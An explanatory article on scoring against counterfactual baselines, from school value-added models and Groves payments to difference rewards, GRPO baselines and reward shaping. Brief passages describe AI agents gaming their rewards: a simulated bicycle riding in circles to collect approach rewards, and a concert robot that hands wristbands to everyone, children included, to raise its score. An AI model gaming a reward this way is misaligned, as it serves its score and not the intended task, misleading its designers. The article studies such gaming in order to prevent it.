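# Scoring against a counterfactual baseline, and how the baseline can be manipulated

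## What it means to score someone against what would have happened anyway

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the person, programme or machine under assessment. An assessor subtracts it from what did happen and treats the difference as that party's contribution. Education ministries use this method to compare schools, funders use it to judge public programmes, and buyers of emission reductions use it to decide how many tonnes to pay for. Some AI researchers have proposed building a baseline into the rewards of AI agents. The method's permanent weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened. Somebody has to estimate or stipulate it, and the party being scored can sometimes influence the number.

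### Why raw outcomes make unfair scores

The obvious alternative is to score people on results alone. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, for example, required US states to hold schools to account for the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" mark in each subject. Reardon and Raudenbush's *Assumptions of Value-Added Models for Estimating School Effects* describes the common complaint that a school whose pupils arrive with weak skills will probably show a lower proficiency rate later, even if every school teaches equally well. The National Research Council's workshop report *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010) describes the opposite error, in which a school with many proficient pupils who are making little progress looks adequate because it enrolled children who were already doing well.

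In England, adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores removed more than two-thirds of the between-school variance in exam results. In *A Comparison of Value-Added Models for School Accountability*, Leckie and Prior (2021) analysed 502,899 pupils in 3,196 state-funded schools who finished secondary education in 2019. Scores at age 11 explained 54% of the variation in exam scores at 16. Differences between schools made up 22.6% of the variation in raw exam scores, but only 6.9% after adjusting for the age-11 scores. Grammar schools, which select their pupils by entrance exam, looked far less impressive after the adjustment.

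Some of that drop could be overcorrection. If stronger pupils tend to end up in better schools, adjusting for pupils' strength also removes part of the schools' real effect. The National Research Council's report warns more generally that an adjustment meant to level the playing field can "reverse the tilt". Still, hardly anyone in this literature defends raw scores as a measure of what a school does, and the disagreement is over what to subtract from them.

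### Potential outcomes

Write Y for the outcome and B for the baseline. The improvement score is

S = Y − B.

The usual choice of B comes from a framework for cause and effect that the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s and Holland (1986) summarized in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Each unit, such as a pupil, a class or a plot of land, has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if the agent acts on the unit, and Y(0) is the result for the same unit over the same period if the agent does not. The agent's effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and a perfect baseline would equal Y(0).

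The unit in Holland's example is a fourth-grader, who could spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, but not both. The test in June shows the potential outcome under the programme the child took, and the other outcome stays unknown. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It applies even to light switches. A person who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark, but this assumes that the lamp doesn't come on by itself, and the person would be less sure if it had been flickering all evening.

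Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume stability, for example that a piece of laboratory equipment would give the same reading today without the treatment as it gave last week. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by comparing many units that got the treatment with many that did not, ideally after assigning them at random. Both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The second is also less suited to scoring. An average effect over a thousand classrooms can help a ministry decide whether to buy a textbook, but a teacher's score concerns one teacher and perhaps thirty children, which is close to the single-unit case that averaging leaves unsolved.

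### One class, five baselines

Suppose a class starts the year with an average score of 50 and ends it at 66. With an ordinary teacher, it would have reached 60. The teacher's true effect, relative to an ordinary colleague, is 6 points.

An assessor sees the 50 and the 66 but never the 60, so has to estimate B. The class and the numbers in the last three rows of the table below are invented, but the kinds of baseline are all in real use.

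| Baseline | Where the number comes from | B | S = Y − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | The class's own score in September | 50 | 16 |
| True counterfactual | What the class would have reached under an ordinary teacher | 60 | 6 |
| Prediction from past data | Average final score of earlier classes that also started at 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Comparison class | Final score of the class next door, which started at 53 | 63 | 3 |
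| Last year's result | Final score of the same teacher's previous class | 64 | 2 |

The teaching is identical in every row, and the score runs from 2 to 16. It helps to split the score in two:

S = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − B].

The first bracket is the effect, which is 6 points in every row. The second is the true counterfactual minus the baseline, which adds 10 points in the first row and subtracts 4 in the last.

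Each baseline rests on a different assumption about Y(0). Subtracting the starting value assumes that the class would have learned nothing all year. Rubin, Stuart and Zanutto (2003), in *A Potential Outcomes View of Value-Added Assessment in Education*, point out that a gain from the starting score is a causal effect only if the pupil would otherwise have stayed at that score, which is unlikely, since children learn and forget things even without formal teaching. A prediction from past data instead assumes that earlier classes are a good guide to this one. (A value-added model is an elaborate version, a regression that predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and often from background.) The choice between the two can affect teachers' rankings as well as their scores. When schools group pupils by earlier results, the starting-value method can rank the better of two teachers second,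 as Dieterle, Guarino and colleagues (2014) show with a simple two-teacher model in *How do Principals Assign Students to Teachers?*.

A comparison class works as a baseline if it ends where this class would have ended under an ordinary teacher. Here the comparison class started three points ahead, which lowers the teacher's score. Last year's result is the oddest of the five baselines. It came from different children, who may have been stronger or weaker. Worse, the same teacher taught them, so the 64 already includes some of the teacher's own effect and is hardly an estimate of the result without the teacher.

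A puzzle that Frederic Lord posed in 1967, and that Rubin and his co-authors retell, suggests that more careful statistics would not settle which baseline is right. A university wants to know whether its canteen diet affects men and women differently. Average weight in each sex is the same in June as in September. One statistician looks at gains, finds none on average for either sex, and reports no difference. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds the men heavier in June, and reports that the diet makes men gain more. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they made different assumptions about Y(0). Every student ate the canteen diet, so the data contain no Y(0) for anyone and can't show which assumption is correct. The first statistician is right if each student would otherwise have stayed at their September weight. The second is right if weight on some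 other diet would have been a linear function of September weight, with the same slope for both sexes.

England uses an improvement score of the predicted kind nationally, called Progress 8. The Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) sets out the method. The Department takes each pupil's exam results across eight subjects at 16, subtracts the national average for pupils who had similar results at 11, and averages the differences over the school. It could not calculate the score for the academic years ending in 2025 and 2026, and it published no substitute. The pupils had sat their exams at 16, so Y was known for all of them, but B could not be calculated because the age-11 tests were cancelled in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic.

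The same children's results at age 7 were an obvious candidate for a replacement baseline. Leckie and Prior had tried this on the 2019 cohort, which had taken tests at both 7 and 11. A University of Bristol briefing, *Progress 8 cannot be calculated for 2025 and 2026*, reports that the change would have put a third of schools in a different performance band and moved a fifth by 500 places or more in the national table, even with the same exam marks. Part of the reason is that a baseline at age 7 makes the score cover nine years of learning, only five of them at secondary school.

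### Without the agent, and with what instead?

In the class example, "without this teacher" meant "with an ordinary teacher", but that is only one possible reading.

If a teacher's class scores 66 and might have risen to 52 with no teacher at all, the teacher's effect is 14 points. Compared with an average teacher, whose class would have reached 60, the effect is 6. But if this teacher had not taken the job, the school would have sent a particular replacement. If that was a temporary teacher under whom the class would have reached 56, the effect is 10. If a gifted colleague had been free instead, and the class would have reached 65, the effect is 1. The teacher is the same in these last two cases, and the effect differs only because of who else was available locally.

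Each of these answers is correct for a different question. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and Rubin and colleagues ask the builders of value-added models whether they are comparing a school with another particular school, an average school, or no school. Parents choosing a school want the comparison with another particular school. A school board comparing its staff may want a comparison with the average. A head deciding whether to keep a teacher should presumably compare that teacher with the actual replacement. The counterfactual also depends on how many children move. Moving one child to another teacher changes the child's classmates, while moving the whole class does not, so the two moves have different counterfactuals if children affect one another's learning.

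Most accountability systems use the average as the baseline, often without much discussion. In Progress 8, the national average for pupils in mainstream schools is zero by construction, so a school can teach better than it did last year and still score worse if other schools improved more. The Department for Education warns that a negative score does not mean the pupils made no progress, and it warns against comparing scores directly from one year to the next.

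The same ambiguity appears in work on AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys the AI agent, and treat anything below it as harm. They also discuss other reference points from earlier work, such as an agent that acts at random and an agent that hands every decision to a human. Another option is an agent that is switched on but does nothing, which can be a bad baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent measured against doing nothing isn't penalized for causing harm that would also have followed from doing nothing. For a moving car, the paper suggests "following the road" as a better default, but acknowledges that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

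### Three ways for a baseline to go wrong

Suppose the assessor has decided that "without the agent" means "with an ordinary teacher," so the right baseline is 60. The score can still be misleading, and it matters a good deal who made it so.

Baseline error is an unintentional gap between the predicted baseline and what would have happened anyway. The prediction from past data was 58 instead of 60, perhaps because flu hit one of the earlier classes, so the teacher's score is 8 instead of 6.

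Selection means choosing which cases count. The formula might predict 60 for each of two classes when, under an ordinary teacher, one would reach 64 and the other 56. The formula is right on average, but a teacher who can tell the classes apart and arranges to get the first will beat the prediction by four points even if she teaches no better than an ordinary teacher.

An agent influences the baseline when its own actions change the reference value. If B is the September score, a teacher can give the September test without warning, so that the children score 45 when they could have managed 50. This raises the final score from 16 to 21 even though nobody has learned more.

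Real systems are exposed to the last two, selection and influence on the baseline. Rubin and his co-authors warn that schools may move more pupils into special education or English-language courses. That can remove weak pupils from the analysis, which is selection. It can also influence the baseline by making the remaining intake look more disadvantaged on paper, which lowers the expected score. In medicine, they report that the recorded incidence of risk factors such as congestive heart failure rose after death rates were introduced for individual physicians, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Recording patients as sicker raises the number of expected deaths, so a physician gets a better score for the same number of actual deaths. They presume that doctors were inflating the records, but some of the rise could also have come from doctors noting conditions they had previously left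 out, and the increase alone does not distinguish between the two.

Baseline error, selection, and a botched September test should be kept apart because they need different remedies. More data and a better model reduce baseline error. They help against selection only as far as the model captures what the teacher knows about the children. They can't correct for a botched September test, because the model takes that test as its input.

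### Scores that reward distance and penalties that punish it

Everything so far concerns an agent who gains by beating the baseline. Baselines also serve a second purpose, which is to limit how much an agent changes. A deviation penalty is a cost that grows with the distance between the actual state and the baseline state:

penalty = k × distance(actual state, baseline state),

where k sets how heavily the change counts. AI impact measures, which charge an AI agent for disturbing its surroundings beyond what its task needs, mostly take this form. Marklund and colleagues draw the same line when they observe that in this literature the baseline serves to measure impact and constrain behaviour, and is not a standard for judging performance.

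The two uses give different results most clearly when the change is an improvement. Suppose a robot mends a vase that would otherwise have stayed broken. An improvement score rewards the robot because the outcome is better than the baseline, but a simple deviation penalty penalizes it because a mended vase is as far from a broken one as a broken vase is from a whole one.

They also make the agent want different baselines. Under an improvement score the agent always wants a low baseline, whereas under a deviation penalty it wants the baseline to match the outcome of its own actions. In the class example, the final score was 66 and the predicted baseline was 58, so the teacher's improvement score is 8. The teacher would like a lower baseline, because at 55 the score would be 11. Suppose the school also wants the rest of the timetable left alone, and penalizes the teacher for every weekly hour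 by which music lessons depart from what they would have been. The class would have had three hours, and the teacher has cut them to one to make room for test practice, so the penalty is for two hours. It would disappear if the school had been going to cut music to one hour anyway, or if the teacher could make it appear so. If the teacher had added music lessons instead, a higher baseline would reduce the penalty.

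## When subtracting a baseline leaves incentives unchanged

An inaccurate baseline makes a score misleading, but it changes what the agent does only if the agent's actions can affect the baseline.

### The independence result

Suppose an agent chooses an action a and wants the highest expected score. Since S = Y − B, the expected score of an action is

E[S | a] = E[Y | a] − E[B | a].

Now suppose that the baseline has the same expected value, b, whichever action the agent takes. For any two actions a and a′, b cancels:

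E[S | a] − E[S | a′] = E[Y | a] − E[Y | a′].

The score therefore ranks actions in the same order as the outcome does, even if b is far from the true counterfactual. If better lesson plans would take the class from 63 to 66, the teacher gains three points by using them whether the baseline is 58, 50 or zero.

The proof assumes that each extra point of expected score is worth the same to the agent. If the school pays a bonus only to teachers who beat the baseline by 10 points, a high baseline can put the bonus out of a teacher's reach and leave her with no incentive to try for it. The proof also assumes that the agent stays in the job. A fixed baseline that is far too high doesn't distort how a teacher teaches, but it can lead her to work somewhere else. Finally, the result applies only when the baseline is subtracted from the score. Under a deviation penalty, even a fixed baseline changes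 the best action.

When the baseline does depend on the action, the agent has a second way to gain. For an action that varies by degree, the score rises at the rate

dS/da = dY/da − dB/da,

so lowering the baseline by a point pays exactly as much as raising the outcome by a point. Suppose the baseline is the September score, and a teacher can either start the syllabus on the first day of term or fill the weeks before the September test with films.

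| Action | Final score Y | September score B | S = Y − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the syllabus at once | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Show films until the test | 63 | 44 | 19 |

Showing the films lowers the children's result by three points but raises the teacher's score by three. The worse action scores higher whenever it lowers the baseline by more than it lowers the outcome. A test from the previous June, before the teacher met the class, would give the same baseline in both rows. With that baseline at 50, the teacher would score 13 with the films and 16 without them. Agents can also affect their later baselines. If B is last year's result, good work this year raises next year's target, which causes the ratchet effect.

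### Groves payments and the Clarke tax

Economists found the same condition while looking for rules that make it worthwhile to tell the truth. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a firm whose head divides a resource among semi-independent units, relying on what their managers report. A manager who cares only about the unit's own profit may do better by sending false information. Under Groves's rule, each manager receives the unit's own profit plus the profit that the head expects all the other units to make, minus a constant. Apart from the constant, each manager is then maximising the whole firm's profit. Groves proved that honest reports and good decisions are each manager's best strategy if the other managers do the same.

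Later versions replace the constant with something more flexible. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) writes the payment to person i as

tᵢ = (total value of the decision to everyone else) + hᵢ(everyone else's reports),

where hᵢ can be any function at all. Add the person's own value for the decision, write −Bᵢ for hᵢ, and the person ends up with the total value of the decision minus Bᵢ. That is an improvement score. A person's report can change the decision, and so the total, but it can't change Bᵢ.

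The best-known choice of Bᵢ, the Clarke pivot rule, is the value that everyone else would have got if person i had not taken part. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, used this idea in a pricing scheme where each person pays a fixed charge that does not depend on their own stated demand. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, illustrate the scheme with three voters choosing between options A and B. Having A instead of B is worth $30 to voter 1 and $40 to voter 3, while having B instead of A is worth $60 to voter 2. A wins by $70 to $60. Without voter 1, B would have won by $60 to $40, so voter 1 pays the $20 difference. Voter 3 pays $30 by the same reasoning, and voter 2, whose vote did not change the result, pays nothing.

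Voter 1 therefore gains $30 − $20 = $10. This equals the total value with voter 1 ($70) minus the best total without voter 1 ($60, from B). The same calculation works for the other voters. If voter 2 lies and says that B is worth $100, B wins and voter 2 pays $70 for something worth $60.

The tax raises $50 in this example, and returning it to the voters would bring back the incentive to misreport. If each voter received a third, voter 2 could gain by claiming $69 instead of $60. A would still win, but the taxes on the other two would rise to $29 and $39, and voter 2's refund would rise by $6. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the money must be wasted or given to non-voters, although they think an equal split would do little harm with more than a hundred or so voters. A refund leaves a voter's incentives unchanged if it depends only on other people's reports. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*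 (2012) shows that every Groves scheme is the Clarke tax plus a refund of that kind.

None of this protects against collusion. If voters 1 and 3 agree to claim $100 each for A, each one's claim changes the other's baseline so that A would win without either one of them, and neither pays anything. Tideman and Tullock admit that suitably designed coalitions can exploit the process.

Independence is necessary as well as sufficient if a scheme must always reach the best decision and make honesty the best policy whatever others do. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves schemes do both. The reason can be seen in a tie, where one person's values make two decisions equal in total value and a slightly stronger preference either way would tip the choice. After payments, that person must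 be indifferent between the two, because otherwise someone just on one side of the tie would gain by lying. The two payments must therefore differ by exactly the difference in what the decisions are worth to everyone else. The rest of each payment is the same for both decisions, so it can't depend on the person's own report.

That argument works only if the set of possible preferences is rich enough to contain the ties. Holmstrom (1979) proved that uniqueness holds if the set is "smoothly connected", as every convex set is, and gave an example of a set without that property for which uniqueness fails.

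Repeated decisions make independence harder to secure, because today's decision can change other people's circumstances and therefore tomorrow's reference term. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (Yoon, 2020) analyses payments that include a correction for this. In each period, the rule refunds or charges the person the difference between the expected future reference term after the actual decision and after a decision that ignores their report.

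### Difference rewards for teams of programs

Designers of systems made of many learning programs face a similar problem. They want each program to pursue a reward of its own in a way that also raises some total, G. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, use a difference reward:

reward of program i = G(all moves) − D(moves of the others).

Program i cannot affect D, so any change in its move shifts its reward and G by the same amount.

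Giving every program G itself would align them just as well. But in a large team, each program's effect on G is hard to separate from the others', and a good D removes much of that noise. The paper tests this on a packing problem where each program places one item and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. With 20 items, after 200 rounds, teams used an average of 3.3 bins with the difference reward and 7.8 with the shared reward. Teams with the difference reward came within one bin of the best result in 72% of runs, compared with none of the runs for teams with the shared reward.

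D in that experiment was G recalculated with the program's move set to a fixed value. Wolpert and Tumer call G minus D the Wonderful Life Utility, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares it to the change in the total if the program "had never existed". But the fixed value doesn't have to represent the program's absence realistically. In a second experiment, simulated consumers chose music formats. One baseline had the consumer choose no format, which is close to the Groves scheme, and another had the consumer choose every format at once. The second baseline was less natural but worked better. Both scores were aligned with G, so the difference came from how easily the programs could learn.

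A program can also influence its baseline through its teammates. If its move at noon changes what another program does at one o'clock, a baseline that keeps the other program's actual move still depends partly on what the first program did. Wolpert and Tumer's *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) deals with this by resetting everything the program's action affects, including at later times.

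Researchers now use difference rewards on teams of language models, with mixed results. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics, with one model writing the reasoning and the other giving the answer. The reasoner's reward was the pair's result minus the result the answerer got alone. On the MATH500 test, this beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. But on a smaller contest set, one of those models fell from 57.5% to 45%.

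*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found a shared reward good enough. It also computed a difference reward by removing one model's notes and having the last model rewrite the report without them. The gap between the two reports partly measured how well the last model handled an unfamiliar input. The model whose notes were removed could not manipulate this baseline, but the baseline was noisy to learn from.

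### Less noise, same direction

The theory behind training with rewards makes the separation between noise and direction exact. Policy-gradient methods have a model sample an action and then adjust its parameters to make that action more or less likely, in proportion to the reward. If π(a) is the probability of action a and R its reward, the adjustment is R × ∇log π(a), where ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. Subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on the action changes the average adjustment by −b times

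Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can raise them all, and the baseline drops out.

For example, a model with one parameter might pick A or B with equal probability, where ∇log π is +½ for A and −½ for B. The reward is 11 for A and 9 for B.

| Baseline | Adjustment after A | Adjustment after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
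| 10 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | −44.5 | +45.5 | +0.5 |

The average update is the same with either baseline, but with a baseline of 10 every sample points in the right direction, while with a baseline of 100 finding that direction takes many samples. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a baseline that is independent of the action adds no bias, but it doesn't always reduce noise compared with a baseline of zero. Their best baseline is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with a larger ∇log π.

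*DeltaTrace* (2026) states the principle in counterfactual terms. If an action is compared with another drawn independently from the same policy, the expected difference equals the action's "advantage", which is how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

### A group average that includes the agent

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, appears to break the rule. It samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so every answer affects its own baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likens this to grading on a curve that includes your own score.

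The damage turns out to be slight. Write R̄ for the average of all G rewards and R̄₋ᵢ for the average without answer i. Then

R̄ = (1/G) Rᵢ + (1 − 1/G) R̄₋ᵢ,

and subtracting both sides from Rᵢ gives

Rᵢ − R̄ = (1 − 1/G)(Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ).

The model draws its G answers independently, so R̄₋ᵢ, the mean reward of the other answers, does not depend on answer i and is a valid baseline. The expected gradient is therefore the correct one multiplied by 1 − 1/G. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO credits the right answer with 0.75, while a leave-one-out baseline credits it with 1. Each wrong answer gets −0.25 instead of −0.33. Every value shrinks by a quarter and the gradient's expected direction stays the same, much as with a smaller step size. With 64 answers, the reduction is under 2%.

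The shrinkage does matter if it varies within one training run. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast code for graphics chips over several rounds of revision. Some attempts dropped out along the way, so the groups were smaller in later rounds. The update shrinks by about 6% in a group of 16 and by half in a group of two, so later rounds got too little weight. They switched to leave-one-out averages to remove the effect.

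The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that the two baselines then give identical results, because the division cancels any constant factor. However, the division introduces a different bias. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), very easy and very hard questions can have little spread in their rewards, and dividing by a small standard deviation inflates their influence.

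Including a participant's own result in the baseline matters more for people than for gradient training. If a teacher's baseline is the average of four classes, including her own, her score rises by only three-quarters of a point for each point she adds to her class's result. If extra work is a burden, she may reasonably do less of it. She can also lower the baseline by making her colleagues' classes do worse, whereas one sampled answer can't affect another.

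### Paying for progress one step at a time

A reward for progress seems to break the independence condition at every step. The baseline for each step is the position after the previous one, and the agent's own actions put it there. Suppose Φ(s) measures how good a position s is, and the agent earns Φ(new position) − Φ(old position) each time it moves. Over T steps the rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

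Every intermediate position is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the end position minus the start position, and the agent had no influence over the start. A step backwards brings a loss now and an equal gain later, so the agent gains nothing by deliberately losing ground.

Designers often add such rewards to a task to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this "potential-based shaping" leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged under two conditions. First, the end position must have a fixed Φ, usually zero, or the agent would also work towards a high Φ at the end. Second, if the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the step reward must be γΦ(new) − Φ(old). Without the γ, an agent with γ = 0.99 that moves from a position worth 0 to one worth 10 and back gains 10 and then loses 10, but the later loss is discounted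 to 9.9, so each round trip nets 0.1. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any step reward of a different form changes the best policy in some environment.

Randløv and Alstrøm had run into the problem a year earlier, when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it rode in circles. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and each metre of approach earns one point. Riding straight there earns 100 points. A loop that goes 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10, so eleven loops earn 110 without reaching the goal. If each metre of moving away had lost one point, each loop would have earned nothing. Rewarding individual steps of a language model's reasoning can fail in the same way.

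### When the agent chooses who is scored

So far the agent could not change the list of cases. Now suppose a tutoring programme can choose its pupils. A formula predicts a score of 60 for each of four pupils, and the tutors cannot change these predictions.

| Pupil | Baseline | Score without tutoring | Score with tutoring | True gain | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 60 | 68 | 8 | 8 |
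| Ben | 60 | 70 | 72 | 2 | 12 |
| Cal | 60 | 50 | 59 | 9 | −1 |
| Dee | 60 | 60 | 63 | 3 | 3 |

The formula is 10 points too low for Ben and 10 too high for Cal, and tutors who have met the two boys may well know this. How much that knowledge helps them depends on how the funder adds up the results. The funder could average the gains over baseline for the pupils served, total the gains for those pupils, or fix the list of four in advance and total the gains for everyone on it, tutored or not.

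| Pupils tutored | True gain | Average over those served | Total over those served | Total over the fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Ana and Cal | 17 | 3.5 | 7 | 17 |
| Ana, Ben and Dee | 13 | 7.7 | 23 | 13 |
| All four | 22 | 5.5 | 22 | 22 |

The average is highest when the programme tutors only Ben, who hardly needs it. The total over those served is highest when the programme turns away Cal, who would gain most. Only the fixed-list total puts the plans in the right order. Its baselines add up to 240 under every plan, so the independence result applies again. It equals the true gain here because the formula's errors cancel. If they did not, every entry in that column would shift by the same amount, and the order would stay the same.

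Better predictions would help with Ben and Cal, but the programme could still raise its average by choosing whom to tutor. Even with perfect baselines, it could tutor Cal alone and report an average gain of 9, against 5.5 for tutoring everyone, although tutoring everyone produces more than twice the total gain. Choosing pupils for their large true gains is sometimes right, as when there are only two places and Ana and Cal are the best choice. The fixed list also has drawbacks, because the funder must test pupils whom the programme never taught, and fluctuations in their results add noise to the score.

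### Riggable events

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) formally defines the kind of influence that the independence result rules out. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. An event X, such as "this customer has a wristband", is unriggable if, after any history so far, its expected value is the same under every policy the agent could follow, and riggable otherwise.

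Their example is a robot that works at a concert. It first gives wristbands at the door to guests it judges to be adults, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are adults, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks a guest for identification. A human checks 1% of the guests whose identification the robot has not seen, corrects any mistake, and deducts a point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one.

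If the robot goes by appearance at the door, it expects 149/300 of a point per guest, or about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband, it expects 0.99. The robot therefore scores higher by giving wristbands to everyone, including children, even though the wristbands were meant to show whom it should serve.

One remedy is to reward the robot for giving a guest a drink according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. That depends only on the guest's age, which the robot can't change, so the event is unriggable. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Always asking would be a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1, but this doesn't matter because the robot uses it only as a reference and doesn't have to follow it. If the robot's model of the world differs from the truth, the calculation must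 use the robot's model.

Another remedy is to count the reward for drinks only for guests whom the human happens to check, as in a random audit. The robot has no control over which guests the human checks. This suits designers who want real human decisions to steer the robot, which isn't possible with a purely hypothetical policy.

The definition also applies to baselines if we replace the expected value of the event with the expected value of B. Each tutored pupil's prediction of 60 is then unriggable, but the sum of the predictions over the pupils served is riggable, because the tutors can make it anything from 60 to 240 by choosing whom to teach.

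## Teacher value-added models and the bias from sorted students

The tutors in the last example picked their own pupils. Schoolteachers rarely can, but whoever assigns children to classrooms usually knows things about them that are not in the data. Economists have argued since the late 2000s about how much these assignments distort teachers' value-added scores. They now agree on most of the numbers but disagree about how to interpret them.

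### The two usual equations

Most value-added models of teachers use one of two equations. The lagged-score version is

Y = c + λP + βX + τ + e.

Here Y is a pupil's score at the end of the year, P is the pupil's score a year earlier, X stands for characteristics such as disability or eligibility for free school lunches, τ is the effect of the teacher, and e is everything else. λ is the share of last year's lead that remains a year later. Researchers estimate c, λ, β and every teacher's τ together, from data on thousands of pupils. A pupil's baseline is c + λP + βX, and a teacher's value-added is roughly the average amount by which her pupils beat their baselines.

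The gain-score version sets λ = 1 and moves the earlier score to the other side:

Y − P = c + βX + τ + e.

This assumes that a pupil who was ten points ahead last year will, with equally good teaching, still be ten points ahead this year, but in practice leads shrink. Rothstein (2009) reports in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* that a North Carolina pupil who was one point ahead of a schoolmate in fourth-grade reading was on average 0.68 points ahead in fifth grade. Some of that shrinkage is due to luck on the day of the earlier test. But even after Rothstein removed the estimated noise, fourth-grade achievement and fifth-grade gains had a correlation of −0.59, so stronger readers did gain less on this scale.

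The score of a single class is noisy, so many systems shrink each estimate towards the average, and shrink it more when the teacher has had fewer pupils. The usual formula multiplies the raw estimate by

V(τ) / (V(τ) + V(e)/n),

where V means variance and n is the number of pupils. If teacher effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the unexplained part of pupils' scores has one of 10, a teacher with 25 pupils keeps half of her raw estimate and a teacher with 100 pupils keeps 80%. Shrinkage deals with luck. If a teacher's baseline is wrong in the same direction every year, the formula treats the error as part of her effect.

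### Two teachers and a gap in starting scores

Dieterle and colleagues use their two-teacher model to work out how far the gain-score equation goes wrong. It misstates the difference between the teachers by

(λ − 1) × (gap between their classes' average earlier scores).

Suppose that λ is 0.7 and that a class under Mr Brown ends the year at 20 + 0.7P on average. Ms Adams is the better teacher, and any class would end four points higher with her. The table shows the results for four ways of dividing the same pupils.

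| Adams's class starts at | Brown's class starts at | Adams's gain | Brown's gain | Adams's lead in gains | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 | 45 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 60 | 40 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| 40 | 60 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

If Adams's class starts 20 points ahead, she loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which is more than her true lead, and the gain-score model ranks her below Brown. If she gets the weaker class, the model exaggerates her lead but still ranks the two teachers correctly. So misranking is a risk mainly where schools give their best teachers the strongest pupils.

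A lagged-score model using the true λ would give a lead of four points in every row. In practice, researchers have to estimate λ, and noise in the earlier test tends to pull the estimate down. If the estimate is 0.6, Adams gets an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2 points in the third row, which come from the lead her pupils already had. The two equations therefore tend to produce errors in opposite directions. Dieterle and colleagues prefer the lagged-score version, citing simulations in which noisy tests did little harm to its rankings.

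Assigning the classes by lot would be fairer to the teachers, but one of them would still get the stronger class in any given year, so the error would average out only over many years.

The choice of equation also affects how real teachers are ranked. Where pupils' earlier reading scores played no detectable part in class assignments, the two equations' rankings of teachers had a correlation of 0.81. Where schools grouped pupils by score, the correlation was 0.59. In mathematics the drop was smaller, from 0.86 to 0.75. The algebra predicts this greater disagreement where pupils are grouped, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which equation is at fault.

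### How common is sorting?

Dieterle and colleagues used records from a large state in the south-eastern United States for the school years 2000–01 to 2007–08. For each grade in each school in each year (26,177 cases), they tested whether a pupil's earlier mathematics score helped predict which teacher the pupil got, holding other characteristics fixed. In schools that ignored scores when assigning teachers, the test would be positive at most about 5% of the time.

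| Share of cases with grouping by earlier score | Fourth grade | Fifth grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools | 21% | 21% | 63% |
| Quarter of schools with lowest enrolment | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| Quarter of schools with highest enrolment | 37% | 37% | 71% |
| Quarter with fewest pupils still learning English | 13% | 13% | 51% |
| Quarter with most pupils still learning English | 25% | 27% | 73% |

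Large schools have more classes to sort children into, but they also supply more data, which makes any sorting easier to detect. The same caution applies to sixth grade, where the average case has about 218 pupils, compared with 85 in fourth grade. However, many children in this state move to middle school in sixth grade. Courses there are more specialized and the staff don't know the children yet, so it is plausible that these schools rely more on test scores to sort them.

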